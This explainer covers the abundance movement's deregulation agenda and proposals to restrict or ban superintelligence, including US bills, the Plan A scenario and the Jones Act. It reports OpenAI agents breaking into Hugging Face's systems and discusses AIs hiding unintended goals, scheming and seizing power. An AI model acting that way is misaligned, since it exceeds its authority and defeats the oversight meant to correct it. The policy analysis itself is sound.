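# Supporting housing, energy and shipping deregulation while restricting advanced AI

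## The abundance movement, AI restriction and the people who support both

The abundance movement is a loose coalition, mostly in the United States, that wants more housing, energy, infrastructure and science. Its members think these things are scarce largely because laws and procedures make them slow, expensive or illegal to build, and they want governments to remove many of those barriers. Some of the same people also want legal limits on the most advanced AI. The most far-reaching limit proposed is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

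Supporting both positions can seem odd at first, because it means asking the state to ease rules for nearly all builders while restricting a few. Supporters also differ widely in how strictly they want AI regulated, and "regulation" can mean anything from a duty to publish a safety plan to a twenty-year prison sentence.

### Where the movement came from

Its best-organized part is the YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard"), who campaign for cities to allow more homes, against local opponents known as NIMBYs. A Mother Jones profile of the California state senator Scott Wiener traces the modern campaign to young professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area who could not find an apartment. They began by fighting for one building at a time. Brian Hanlon, one of the founders, decided that this would never work in rich towns full of jobs, which had no reason to vote themselves more neighbors, and in 2017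 he began pressing for state laws that take away a city's power to refuse. The idea spread. States passed 10 bills to increase housing supply in the second half of 2022 and 104 in the first half of 2025. (Most legislatures do the bulk of their work in the first half of the year, so the comparison flatters the trend somewhat.)

Los Angeles is the clearest example of the zoning limits YIMBYs object to. In the 1970s the city had about 2.8 million people, and its zoning rules left room, in theory, for 10.5 million. The city then rewrote the rules to allow only 4.1 million. Today 3.9 million people live there, so the rules leave room for about 5 percent more.

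In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer borrows $10 million at 8 percent interest to buy a lot near a train station and hopes to build 80 flats, which puts the cost of land at $125,000 per flat. Zoning allows only 40, which raises it to $250,000. The city holds public meetings, where neighbors complain about shadows, traffic and street parking. When the city approves the project anyway, one of them sues under the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that opponents of housing have used to argue that new buildings and new residents damage the environment. The suit delays the project by two years, which adds $1.6 million in simple interest, or $40,000 per flat, even if the neighbor loses. The land now costs $290,000 per flat instead of $125,000, before legal fees and construction.

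Research on whether looser rules lower rents is less settled than campaigners tend to suggest. Mother Jones cites a 2023 review which found that allowing denser construction produces more homes in the long run, mostly raises property values and may lower rents. Aaron Peskin, who spent almost 20 years on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and often opposed Wiener there, argues that homes get built when the economy booms, when interest rates and construction costs are low, or when government pays. The imaginary building partly supports his point, since the same two years would cost half as much at 4 percent interest, but cheaper credit would not have made the other 40 flats legal.

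Besides housing advocates, the movement includes clean-energy and nuclear advocates, who ran into similar trouble with reactors, solar farms and power lines. They took up permitting reform, which means shortening or removing the reviews and approvals a project needs. Many of them call themselves ecomodernists and believe people protect nature best by using more technology, including nuclear power. A third group, known as progress studies, asks why scientific and economic progress seems to have slowed since the mid-twentieth century and how to speed it up.

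An organizer of the movement's annual conference, writing in Breakthrough Journal just after the November 2026 midterm elections, dates the merger of these groups to the covid years, when shortages, remarkably fast vaccines and then inflation made supply look like the common problem. The journalist Derek Thompson named it "the abundance agenda" in 2022, according to The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*. In 2025, he and the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein published *Abundance*, a bestseller that argues for more housing, infrastructure, clean energy and innovation, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)*.

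By then the movement had think tanks, including the Institute for Progress and the Abundance Institute, and had held its first conference in 2024. It has since gained a caucus in Congress and a network of state and local officials. The Breakthrough Journal writer, who is not neutral, counts the ROAD to Housing Act among the movement's wins and describes it as one of the few major bipartisan laws of the 2025–26 Congress. Ordinary supporters are harder to find. The New Republic, which is hostile to the movement, calls it "grass-tops", meaning a campaign to influence elites that hopes to grow a mass following later. The conference organizer partly agrees, saying that the YIMBYs have been the most successful faction at building a popular following and that wider mobilization is an "unsolved problem".

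### What "restricting AI" can mean

AI restriction, in the broad sense, is any legal limit on developing advanced AI. Most proposals target frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Laws usually define these by the amount of computing power or money used to train them.

Disclosure is the mildest restriction. A developer keeps every decision in its own hands but has to tell the public how it makes them. California has had such a law since January 2026. SB 53, by the same Scott Wiener, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. In the wider debate over AI, the term usually means mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican,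 and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a national version called the Great American AI Act. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) describes a duty to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk, security and safeguards on deployment. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* also mentions incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The draft would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years, presumably including SB 53. Critics feared that this would stop states from passing anything stronger.

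The June draft also included audits by someone other than the developer. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the Frontier Act, which centers on such audits. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would let a new under secretary of commerce license the independent organizations that assess AI companies, and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill was still pending in mid-September, when the House had one working week left before a break that lasted until after the midterms.

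Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has pitched a narrower design to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. Registered evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would inspect each lab and its models from time to time. A model could be released unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington to block it. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

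Licensing reverses that burden by requiring developers to get permission first. The closest bipartisan proposal is a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit it to the Department of Energy for testing before release and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. The tests would look for loss of control, use as a weapon and "scheming behavior", among other things. The bill stops slightly short of licensing because developers would have to take part in the tests but not pass them. It has not become law. An October 2026 opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, called for licensing of frontier AI and complained that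 the United States had neither licensing nor independent pre-deployment testing backed by a legal power to stop deployment.

A pause halts development for everyone until some condition is met, while a ban has no built-in end. The main American proposal for either is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has written its rules. The summary does not specify how capable a system must be to count as advanced. After the pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), advanced systems would need federal approval before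 deployment, which is full licensing. Superintelligence would stay illegal permanently. People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

The bill's reach depends heavily on its definition of superintelligence. The summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That threshold is far lower than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and a determined prosecutor might argue that models already on sale meet it. The Los Angeles Times reports that the bill applies to a system that "exceeds" human ability, which would be much narrower. Both versions also cover AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

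The sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23, 2026, with the support of some employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly AI newsletter, was more hopeful that month, writing in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* that it was suddenly "not so crazy to think such a thing might pass". So far, the newspaper's assessment has held up better. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in late November Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was still pleading with Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, saying that it could not wait until 2027. New York state did impose a year-long moratorium in 2026, but it applied to very large new data centers, the buildings that house AI computers, and did not make it illegal to train AI. *FP! Week In Review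 #41*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, which opposes such measures, expects the wider backlash to make data centers slower and more expensive to build.

### The October 2025 statement

The demand for a ban had reached a wide audience a year before the Sanders bill. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released its short *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead. An early count on the statement's site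 listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

This ban is conditional, unlike the permanent one in the Sanders–Casar bill, although the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions are met. Its definition of the AI to be banned is also narrower, covering AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and it begins by saying that other AI tools could improve health and prosperity. Some critics objected that the signatories were demanding a halt without knowing how to build such AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *AI 140 Trying to Hold the Line*, considered this objection backwards, because if nobody knows how to build it safely, the critics' alternative is to build it anyway.

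### Weak and strong forms of the combined position

The weak form of the combined position is that governments should deregulate building and require AI developers to disclose how they keep their models safe. People can support this without believing that superintelligence is near, or even possible. Wiener is the clearest example of a supporter in elected office. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, funds work on both housing reform and AI safety, so it is also closer to the weak form than the strong one.

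The strong form of this position is to build everything except superintelligence. Its premise is that even people who oppose most restrictions on building and technology should restrict superintelligence, chiefly because a mistake with it might be impossible to undo. No prominent writer appears to have used the exact phrase "build everything except superintelligence", but several have come close. *Ninety-Five Theses on AI*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says a person can be an "accelerationist" on housing, transportation, healthcare and space and "still be concerned about future AI risks". This covers a similarly broad range of fields, but it expresses concern about AI without calling for a ban. The theses also reject the choice between speeding up and slowing down, arguing that the path a technology takes usually matters more than its pace.

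*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay by a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argues for a prohibition that would close "the Gates" to superintelligence and to uncontrollable AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board). The essay's website adds, "but do build many other forms of AI". This call to build covers only AI, not apartments or power lines.

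Mowshowitz comes closest to combining the two. He founded Balsa Research, a small organization that works on housing and on repealing the Jones Act, the 1920 law that reserves shipping between US ports for ships built, owned, crewed and registered in the United States. He has also defended the call not to build superintelligence "right now". That wording allows for building it later, so his position is closer to the October statement than to the Sanders bill. Sanders and Casar want the ban, but they come from the progressive wing of the Democratic Party, and their bill does not address housing.

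Holding both views can be uncomfortable. *Conflicted on AI Politics* is an essay on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and was an early source of money and staff for AI safety. Its author wants AI to go slower and so has common cause with AI's opponents, but also thinks that the reflex of dwelling on the downsides of change has done real harm by blocking homes and nuclear plants, and is uneasy about encouraging it.

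Others in and around the movement oppose making an exception for AI. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the idea of effectively outlawing advanced AI in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (September 2026) that fear of AI had gained acceptance among abundance supporters.

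This reflects a disagreement about what kind of technology AI is. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, the car and the internet. If it is, the usual abundance case for building more also applies to AI. The newsletter Slow Boring suggests that most people who sound cheerful about AI probably don't expect superintelligence to arrive, rather than having considered it and decided it will go well.

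## The argument for deregulating housing and restricting superintelligence

People who want an exception for superintelligence often agree with the abundance movement about almost everything else. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that preventing technological progress is "historically one of the worst possible bets". He thinks a little of it causes needless poverty and death, and a lot of it can trap a whole civilization in pessimism. But he doubts this justifies ignoring a technology that might be catastrophic. Promising to block technology only for a good reason doesn't help, because everyone who blocks something believes they have one, including the neighbor who sues to stop an apartment block.

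People who support deregulating housing but restricting superintelligence need reasons for the restriction that don't also apply to housing. They have offered several, and a person can accept some without accepting the others.

### What makes superintelligence different from a building

Mistakes in housing are usually fixable. If a new block leaks or is badly placed, the owner can repair it, the neighbors can complain and the city can change its building code before the next one goes up. This works because people notice the fault while they can still correct it.

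Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, thinks advanced AI might not give people the chance to correct their mistakes. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he warned of "hidden failures", in which an AI might end up with goals its developers never intended and conceal them until it no longer had to. Luisa Rodriguez asked why companies couldn't just keep learning from accidents, as OpenAI presumably would from the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Kokotajlo replied that developers may be unable to find some catastrophic errors by testing. This reason for restricting AI applies only to systems capable enough to hide a fault from their testers and resist correction afterwards, and not to the chatbots sold today, which companies can correct or withdraw.

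The harm from a bad building is also local, so a collapse in Los Angeles does not damage buildings in Lagos. The scientist Michael Nielsen makes a similar point about violence in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He notes that when Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, the country grieved, but humanity as a whole was never in danger. Nielsen worries that science will eventually turn up "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity, such as a method for making a deadly pandemic. He thinks such recipes probably exist and that superintelligence would help people find them much sooner. On this view, even a perfectly obedient system is dangerous, because a doomsday cult could give it orders.

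Another reason is that an AI company could cause losses far larger than it could cover. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by Kokotajlo's colleagues, argues that AI companies won't choose the safer or more socially useful path and will "choose what the market wants". Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. As an invented example, suppose a company worth $1 trillion would earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a system early, with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 trillion. Society's expected loss is $1 trillion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and early release looks profitable for its shareholders. Housing developers create externalities too, but seldom ones a hundred times larger than the company's value. Lawmakers usually deal with externalities through liability and insurance,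 which would be of little use if a catastrophe left nobody to sue.

The most disputed reason is that a superintelligent system might pursue goals, which a building cannot do. Kokotajlo compares AI with nuclear weapons, which he considers much less dangerous to the country that owns them because they are extremely unlikely to go off by accident and a president could hardly use them to become a dictator. He thinks superintelligence would be very useful for seizing power at home, and that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on the people who built them.

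Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, rejected this view in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He argued that AI is math and code that people own and control, and that it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". That was easier to believe in 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's computers, which makes them unlike a toaster whether or not they wanted anything. Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government and has criticized Kokotajlo's group at length, makes a more careful version of Andreessen's point. He accepts that AI could become extremely capable but doubts that it must arrive as a single entity with "drives of its own". Kokotajlo's colleagues reply that they expect many AIs with different goals, and that engineers at AI companies talk about a model's motivations because it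 helps them predict the model's behavior.

Some of the other reasons depend on which side of this dispute is right. If AI systems have no goals, they have nothing to conceal, and most of Kokotajlo's worry about hidden failures goes away. Nielsen's worry about doomsday cults and the problem of companies risking other people's lives would remain.

### A worked example

A simple calculation can show how someone might approve nearly every building and still refuse superintelligence. Suppose a project brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss L if it goes badly, and the probability that it goes badly is p. The expected benefit is (1 − p) × B and the expected loss is p × L. The project is worth approving when the expected benefit is larger, which happens when

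p < B / (B + L)

These numbers are illustrative. For a housing block, let B be 20 and L be 5. The threshold is 20/25, or 80 percent, so the city should approve the block unless the chance of it going badly is higher than that. For superintelligence, let B be 100, the value of having it ten years sooner, and let L be 10,000. The threshold is 100/10,100, or about 1 percent. Superintelligence therefore has to pass a far stricter test in this example, even though its benefit is five times as large.

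| Illustrative case | B | L | Approve if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing block | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Superintelligence | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Superintelligence, benefit ten times larger | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Superintelligence, loss ten times smaller | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Superintelligence, both changes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, so multiplying the benefit by ten has the same effect as dividing the loss by ten. The two sides disagree about L, B and p.

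Andreessen calls developing AI a "moral obligation" and expects it to improve nearly everything people care about. The research organization RAND has tried to estimate an upper bound on the economic benefit. It compared a world where AI only assists people with one where AI can replace workers completely, and found that annual GDP growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average in the second. Over ten years, that would make the economy roughly 45 percent larger than in the first. But RAND assumes that the AI is safe and does what people intend, so its figure is an estimate of B, not of p or L.

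Skeptics of superintelligence dispute the size of the loss. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, complains in his 2026 essay *2023* that many people in AI safety assume superintelligence could "do anything". The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), describes "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like him, who don't. If Ball and Lee are right, both L and p should be much lower. Views on p alone vary enormously, from Kokotajlo's "more likely than not" to Andreessen's claim that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

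The value chosen for B also depends on the limit being temporary. A permanent ban would give up everything superintelligence could ever bring, rather than the ten years of benefits lost to a ten-year delay. That loss might be as large as the one the ban prevents, and then the threshold would be closer to 50 percent. So the calculation supports a conditional halt, like the one in the October 2025 statement, much better than it supports the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill.

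It also treats waiting as perfectly safe, and hardly anyone believes that. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments follow his own plan. If q is the risk that remains after a delay, then going ahead now is worthwhile only when

p < (B + q × L) / (B + L)

With q at 15 percent and the same B and L, the threshold rises from 1 percent to just under 16 percent, so hurrying is acceptable only if it adds less than one percentage point to the risk that would exist anyway. If waiting doesn't make superintelligence safer, there is no reason to wait, however terrible the catastrophe would be. People who want a delay therefore have to explain how the extra time would be used to reduce the risk.

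### Objections and replies

A large enough imagined loss could justify banning anything. If the housing block had the same L as superintelligence, its threshold would fall from 80 percent to 0.2 percent, and a neighbor could stop it by claiming it might somehow start a war. Andreessen thinks people worried about AI already reason like this, and that their kind of precaution could justify "large amounts of physical violence and death".

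The usual reply is that an objector has to explain how the disaster would happen. The neighbor can't, so p for the apartment block is practically zero and the block passes even the stricter test. Another reply, from Alexander's essay, is that delay also risks huge losses. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics could kill enormous numbers of people, and AI might help prevent them. He expects these dangers to accumulate as the delay goes on and AI becomes safer, until waiting longer does more harm than good. He guesses this would take decades, not centuries.

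These replies explain why the argument for restriction doesn't apply to housing, but they don't limit it to AI. Nielsen also fears nanotechnology and pathogens, and at one point he describes science and technology in general as the fundamental threat, though he adds that he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. Anyone who accepts the exception for AI should probably expect to accept a few more. Even Krier, who prefers trial and error nearly everywhere, allows for precaution in biosecurity.

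Nobody can measure p, either. Andreessen asks what the testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it. Nielsen thinks it is fair to demand a detailed argument, since Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein took detailed claims about fission to President Roosevelt, not just a bad feeling. But he gives three reasons why such an argument is hard to produce for superintelligence. If people can already describe a route to disaster, discovering it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who worked out a detailed route to extinction would be wise not to publish it. All three reasons are reasonable, but they would also make a false alarm hard to refute.

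The better reply is that not knowing p doesn't make it small. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that Andreessen is right and the risk is zero, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent. That person should act as if p were 5 percent, which is five times the threshold in the illustration. On those numbers, a person would have to be very confident that the danger isn't real, rather than just unconvinced that it is, to approve superintelligence now. This argument only works if the threshold is near 1 percent, though, and that depends on L, which is also a guess.

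Abundance supporters have good reason to fear that a temporary limit would become permanent. They have spent years fighting zoning rules and a 1970 environmental law that stayed in force long after their side effects were clear. Andreessen, writing about controls on online speech, insists that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". Krier worries that the inspectors and monitoring devices used to enforce a limit under Kokotajlo's plan could also become tools of repression.

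Alexander thinks a limit on AI is more likely to collapse too early than to last too long. His examples are the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The comparison is imperfect, because a treaty fails when one side leaves, while a domestic law stays in force until there are enough votes to repeal it. A limit agreed between governments and then written into national law could follow either pattern. Not all supporters want a fixed end date. Kokotajlo would let a pause continue indefinitely if nobody had worked out how to make superintelligence safe, and Alexander is prepared to wait until 2100 for the final step.

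Finally, "superintelligence" may be too vague to write into law, as the conflicting accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill suggest. Nielsen's definition is close to the usual one, but he excludes tasks that people already do almost as well as possible, like noughts and crosses, and treats poetry as a borderline case. His definition is clear enough for an essay, but a prosecutor would need one that a court could check.

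Most serious proposals regulate the hardware, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge an AI's intelligence. The AI Futures Project's plan begins with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI), at a cost of about $100 million. Governments then spend a year tracing the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*).

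But the rule would work less well over time. Alexander expects that AI that now takes a city-sized data center to train may one day need only the kind of hardware a university has. Lawmakers would then have to monitor universities or accept that the rule no longer worked. One critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan would go further and restrict what researchers may publish. An author of the plan replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and that limits on speech are generally bad, but didn't rule out such restrictions.

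### Plan A: superintelligence delayed to 2040

The AI Futures Project became well known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race between the United States and China ends in human extinction or rule by a tiny group. On July 9, 2026, it released a sequel, *AI 2040*, about what governments should do instead. Most of the economy speeds up dramatically in the new scenario, so Axios' *First look* (2026) was only half right to summarize the advice as "slow everything down". *AI 2040* presents its preferred course, Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would arrive without intervention. Alexander wrote some of the text, so he isn't a neutral source.

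The plan starts in 2029, when the American president proposes a deal and China accepts. Both countries declare where their AI chips are and admit each other's inspectors. They pause all new training but let companies keep running the models they already have. By the end of that year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its computing power. Research restarts in 2030, and nearly all of it is public. Companies build steadily more capable systems until 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field and the two governments pause development again. For the next several years, AIs confined to guarded data centers work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want. Regulators wait until 2040 to let companies move carefully toward superintelligence.

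That is what the authors say people would do with the extra time. They think the deal would eventually fall apart, so they don't recommend a much longer delay. A country might also use chips hidden from the inspectors to build a dangerous AI in secret, although Alexander says that would take more than a decade.

Eli Lifland, one of the plan's six authors, estimates that governments which tried Plan A would have a 72 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover, against 25 percent if the United States raced ahead. By his figures, racing adds 47 percentage points to the risk, far above the limit of less than one point in the illustrative calculation. Even if he overstates the value of delay twentyfold, racing would still add more than two points. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and five of the six authors put the chance that Plan A happens at between 3 and 15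 percent.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, would prefer a complete shutdown. He fears that people working with AIs on alignment would settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. One of the plan's authors has conceded that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

In the scenario, real GDP grows by about 50 percent in 2032, according to Hamamoto, who checked the text in October 2026. American growth is usually around 3 percent, according to a footnote in the scenario. AIs and robots do about 20 percent of all labor in 2032, measured by economic value, and about 85 percent by 2035. The employment rate falls from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038. The government charges companies for permits to run computers and robots. It uses most of the money to pay every American adult a "citizen's dividend", which rises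 from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035.

Other accounts of the plan give different figures. Rodriguez and Cox report growth of about 85 percent by 2032–33, with only 8 percent of Americans working by 2036–37. Alexander writes that the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have kept revising the scenario since its release, which may explain some of the differences. Every version describes an economy unlike any that has existed. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers", which seems fair given the growth in their scenario.

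Housing also improves in Kokotajlo's scenario, with people living in new apartment buildings that large numbers of robots put up within the past few years. According to a footnote, land becomes more expensive while most manufactured goods become very cheap. Zoning would presumably matter more than it does now, because it could still prohibit a building that robots could construct almost for free.

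James Pethokoukis, whose complaint about fear of AI in the abundance movement appeared two months later, finds all this impossible to believe. In July, *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026) adapted an old courtroom rule, "false in one thing, false in everything", and proposed that one plainly absurd premise can make a whole scenario absurd. In his summary of the article in Faster, Please!, he identifies that premise as economic growth of 50 percent in 2032 and an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, with employment falling to 12 percent. If the economy doubled in each of the five years after 2032, it would end up about 48 times its 2031 size, which would take roughly 130 years at 3 percent annual growth. He also thinks a furious public reaction would be certain, and notes that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs.

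He is right that these numbers are far outside the usual range. Even the "extreme change" case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP only 32 percent higher by 2030. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI able to do every human task would bring "absolutely explosive growth", but leaves this possibility out of its analysis. RAND does allow for AI replacing human workers completely and still finds an average gain of only 3.8 points a year.

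To get from there to 50 or 100 percent, machines have to build more machines very quickly. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively estimates that robots able to copy themselves could double in number in about a year using current physical technology and plentiful AI labor. The world's most recent doubling of robots took six years. Krier thinks the plan goes wrong here because its economic model jumps too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and properly integrated into businesses. This seems the more useful version of Pethokoukis's objection, because people could check that step as robots improve.

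Rejecting the growth figures doesn't refute the case for delay. Pethokoukis says his problem isn't so much with the technology, and that superintelligence could come sooner rather than later. If shortages of materials, slow approvals and angry voters would hold back an economy run by expert-level AI, they would probably hold back the gains from superintelligence too. That would make B smaller and the case for waiting somewhat stronger. But the same obstacles might also make superintelligence less dangerous by delaying an AI that needed factories to do harm, though they might not delay one that needed only a pathogen. Mowshowitz calls the projections "overly optimistic, but not crazy" and thinks the plan would survive much slower growth.

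Alexander's defense is weaker on politics. He likes Plan A partly because it would produce enough wealth to satisfy both people who want to slow down and people who want to speed up. Without explosive growth, there would be no million-dollar dividend, and a government would have to ask voters to accept mass unemployment while offering them much less.

The growth could also make a failure of the deal worse. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden towers, though he admits the analogy is flawed. If the deal broke down after years of building data centers, AI systems could improve one another perhaps ten times faster than they would have at the start. Kokotajlo concedes that computing power might be ten or even a hundred times greater by then.

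The proposed remedy is to put the new data centers where a rival could easily threaten them, so China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to seize China's data centers, and China would destroy the computers before the two countries reached them. Kyle Corbitt, one of the readers Mowshowitz quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers there, "no matter how good the economics are".

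## Balsa Research: shipping and housing reform from an AI safety writer

Zvi Mowshowitz founded Balsa Research in 2022 to pursue American policy reforms he thought others were neglecting. He had no plans to involve it in AI, the main subject of his newsletter, but by late 2023 it had four causes: the Jones Act, federal housing policy, environmental review and, "inevitably", AI. Mowshowitz (2023) explained in *Balsa Update and General Thank You* that the Jones Act came first.

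Mowshowitz was looking for "low-hanging fruit" and thought repealing the Jones Act qualified, although unions have defended the law for generations. He expected repeal to bring large gains and to leave so few losers that the government could compensate them all. In *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920*, an essay from around the start of 2025, he argued that critics had shown many times how badly the law works, but nobody had prepared the studies and the compensation deal that Congress would need to repeal it.

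The philanthropist John Arnold also favors repeal but thinks it is hopeless because of the unions. Mowshowitz would buy the unions' support, if necessary by offering $2 million to any worker who didn't get a better union job. He also expects repeal to create work for dockworkers, because more ships would call at ports that unions already control. His plan does not address the trucking and railroad unions, which one of his readers argued would be more dangerous opponents than the shipyards because cheap coastal shipping would take business from them.

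### How the Jones Act raises the cost of shipping

Any ship that carries cargo between American ports must be American-built, American-registered, American-crewed and at least 75 percent American-owned. These conditions apply to a ship sailing from Los Angeles to Honolulu, but not to one sailing from Shanghai to Los Angeles.

The building requirement adds the most cost. American shipyards charge four to five times as much as foreign ones, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose a tanker costs $50 million in South Korea and $200 million in the United States. Over a 25-year working life, the extra $150 million comes to $6 million a year, or more than $16,000 a day, before interest.

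American crews also cost more. In 2011, the US Maritime Administration found that crews accounted for 68 percent of the daily operating costs of American ships and 35 percent of those of foreign ships. Mowshowitz calculates from this that an American crew costs six times as much. If all other costs are equal, as he assumes, it actually costs about four times as much, which would still double the ship's total operating cost. American registration also adds a 50 percent duty on routine repairs in foreign shipyards. The ownership rule costs little, and he would keep it if that reassured people who worry about foreign control.

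High prices have also shrunk the fleet. The number of eligible ships fell from 181 in 2000 to 93 by 2019, according to Econofact. Olney (2020) argues in *Cabotage Sabotage* that the building requirement became harder to meet because foreign competition helped close most American shipyards. Anyone who needs a ship at short notice may therefore find none available.

Balsa Research's *The Jones Act Index* (2026) compares the cost of moving one ton of freight one mile:

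| Route or method | Cost per ton-mile |
|---|---|
| Long Beach to Honolulu (Jones Act) | $0.28 |
| Jacksonville to San Juan (Jones Act) | $0.23 |
| Long-haul trucking in the United States | $0.09–0.11 |
| Shanghai to Los Angeles | $0.04–0.06 |
| Netherlands to Spain | $0.02–0.12 |

Sea freight is usually much cheaper than trucking, but on these figures the Jones Act routes cost at least twice as much. A business sending goods from Houston to New York can use a truck instead, but a business in Honolulu has to pay because there is no road. The comparison is rough because Balsa based the Honolulu figure on one company's price for a single container and the San Juan figure on a 2012 report.

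### Where the cargo goes instead

Balsa Research's *Where Jones Act Vessels Go* (2025) examined the last 15 port calls of each of the 93 remaining ships, using how deep a ship sat in the water to judge whether it was loaded. The cargo ships nearly all served Hawaii, Alaska, Puerto Rico or Guam, and the tankers mostly worked where pipelines were full or didn't exist. Only one ship regularly carried other cargo between mainland ports, and it was a small vessel that takes rocket parts from Alabama to launch sites in Florida and California.

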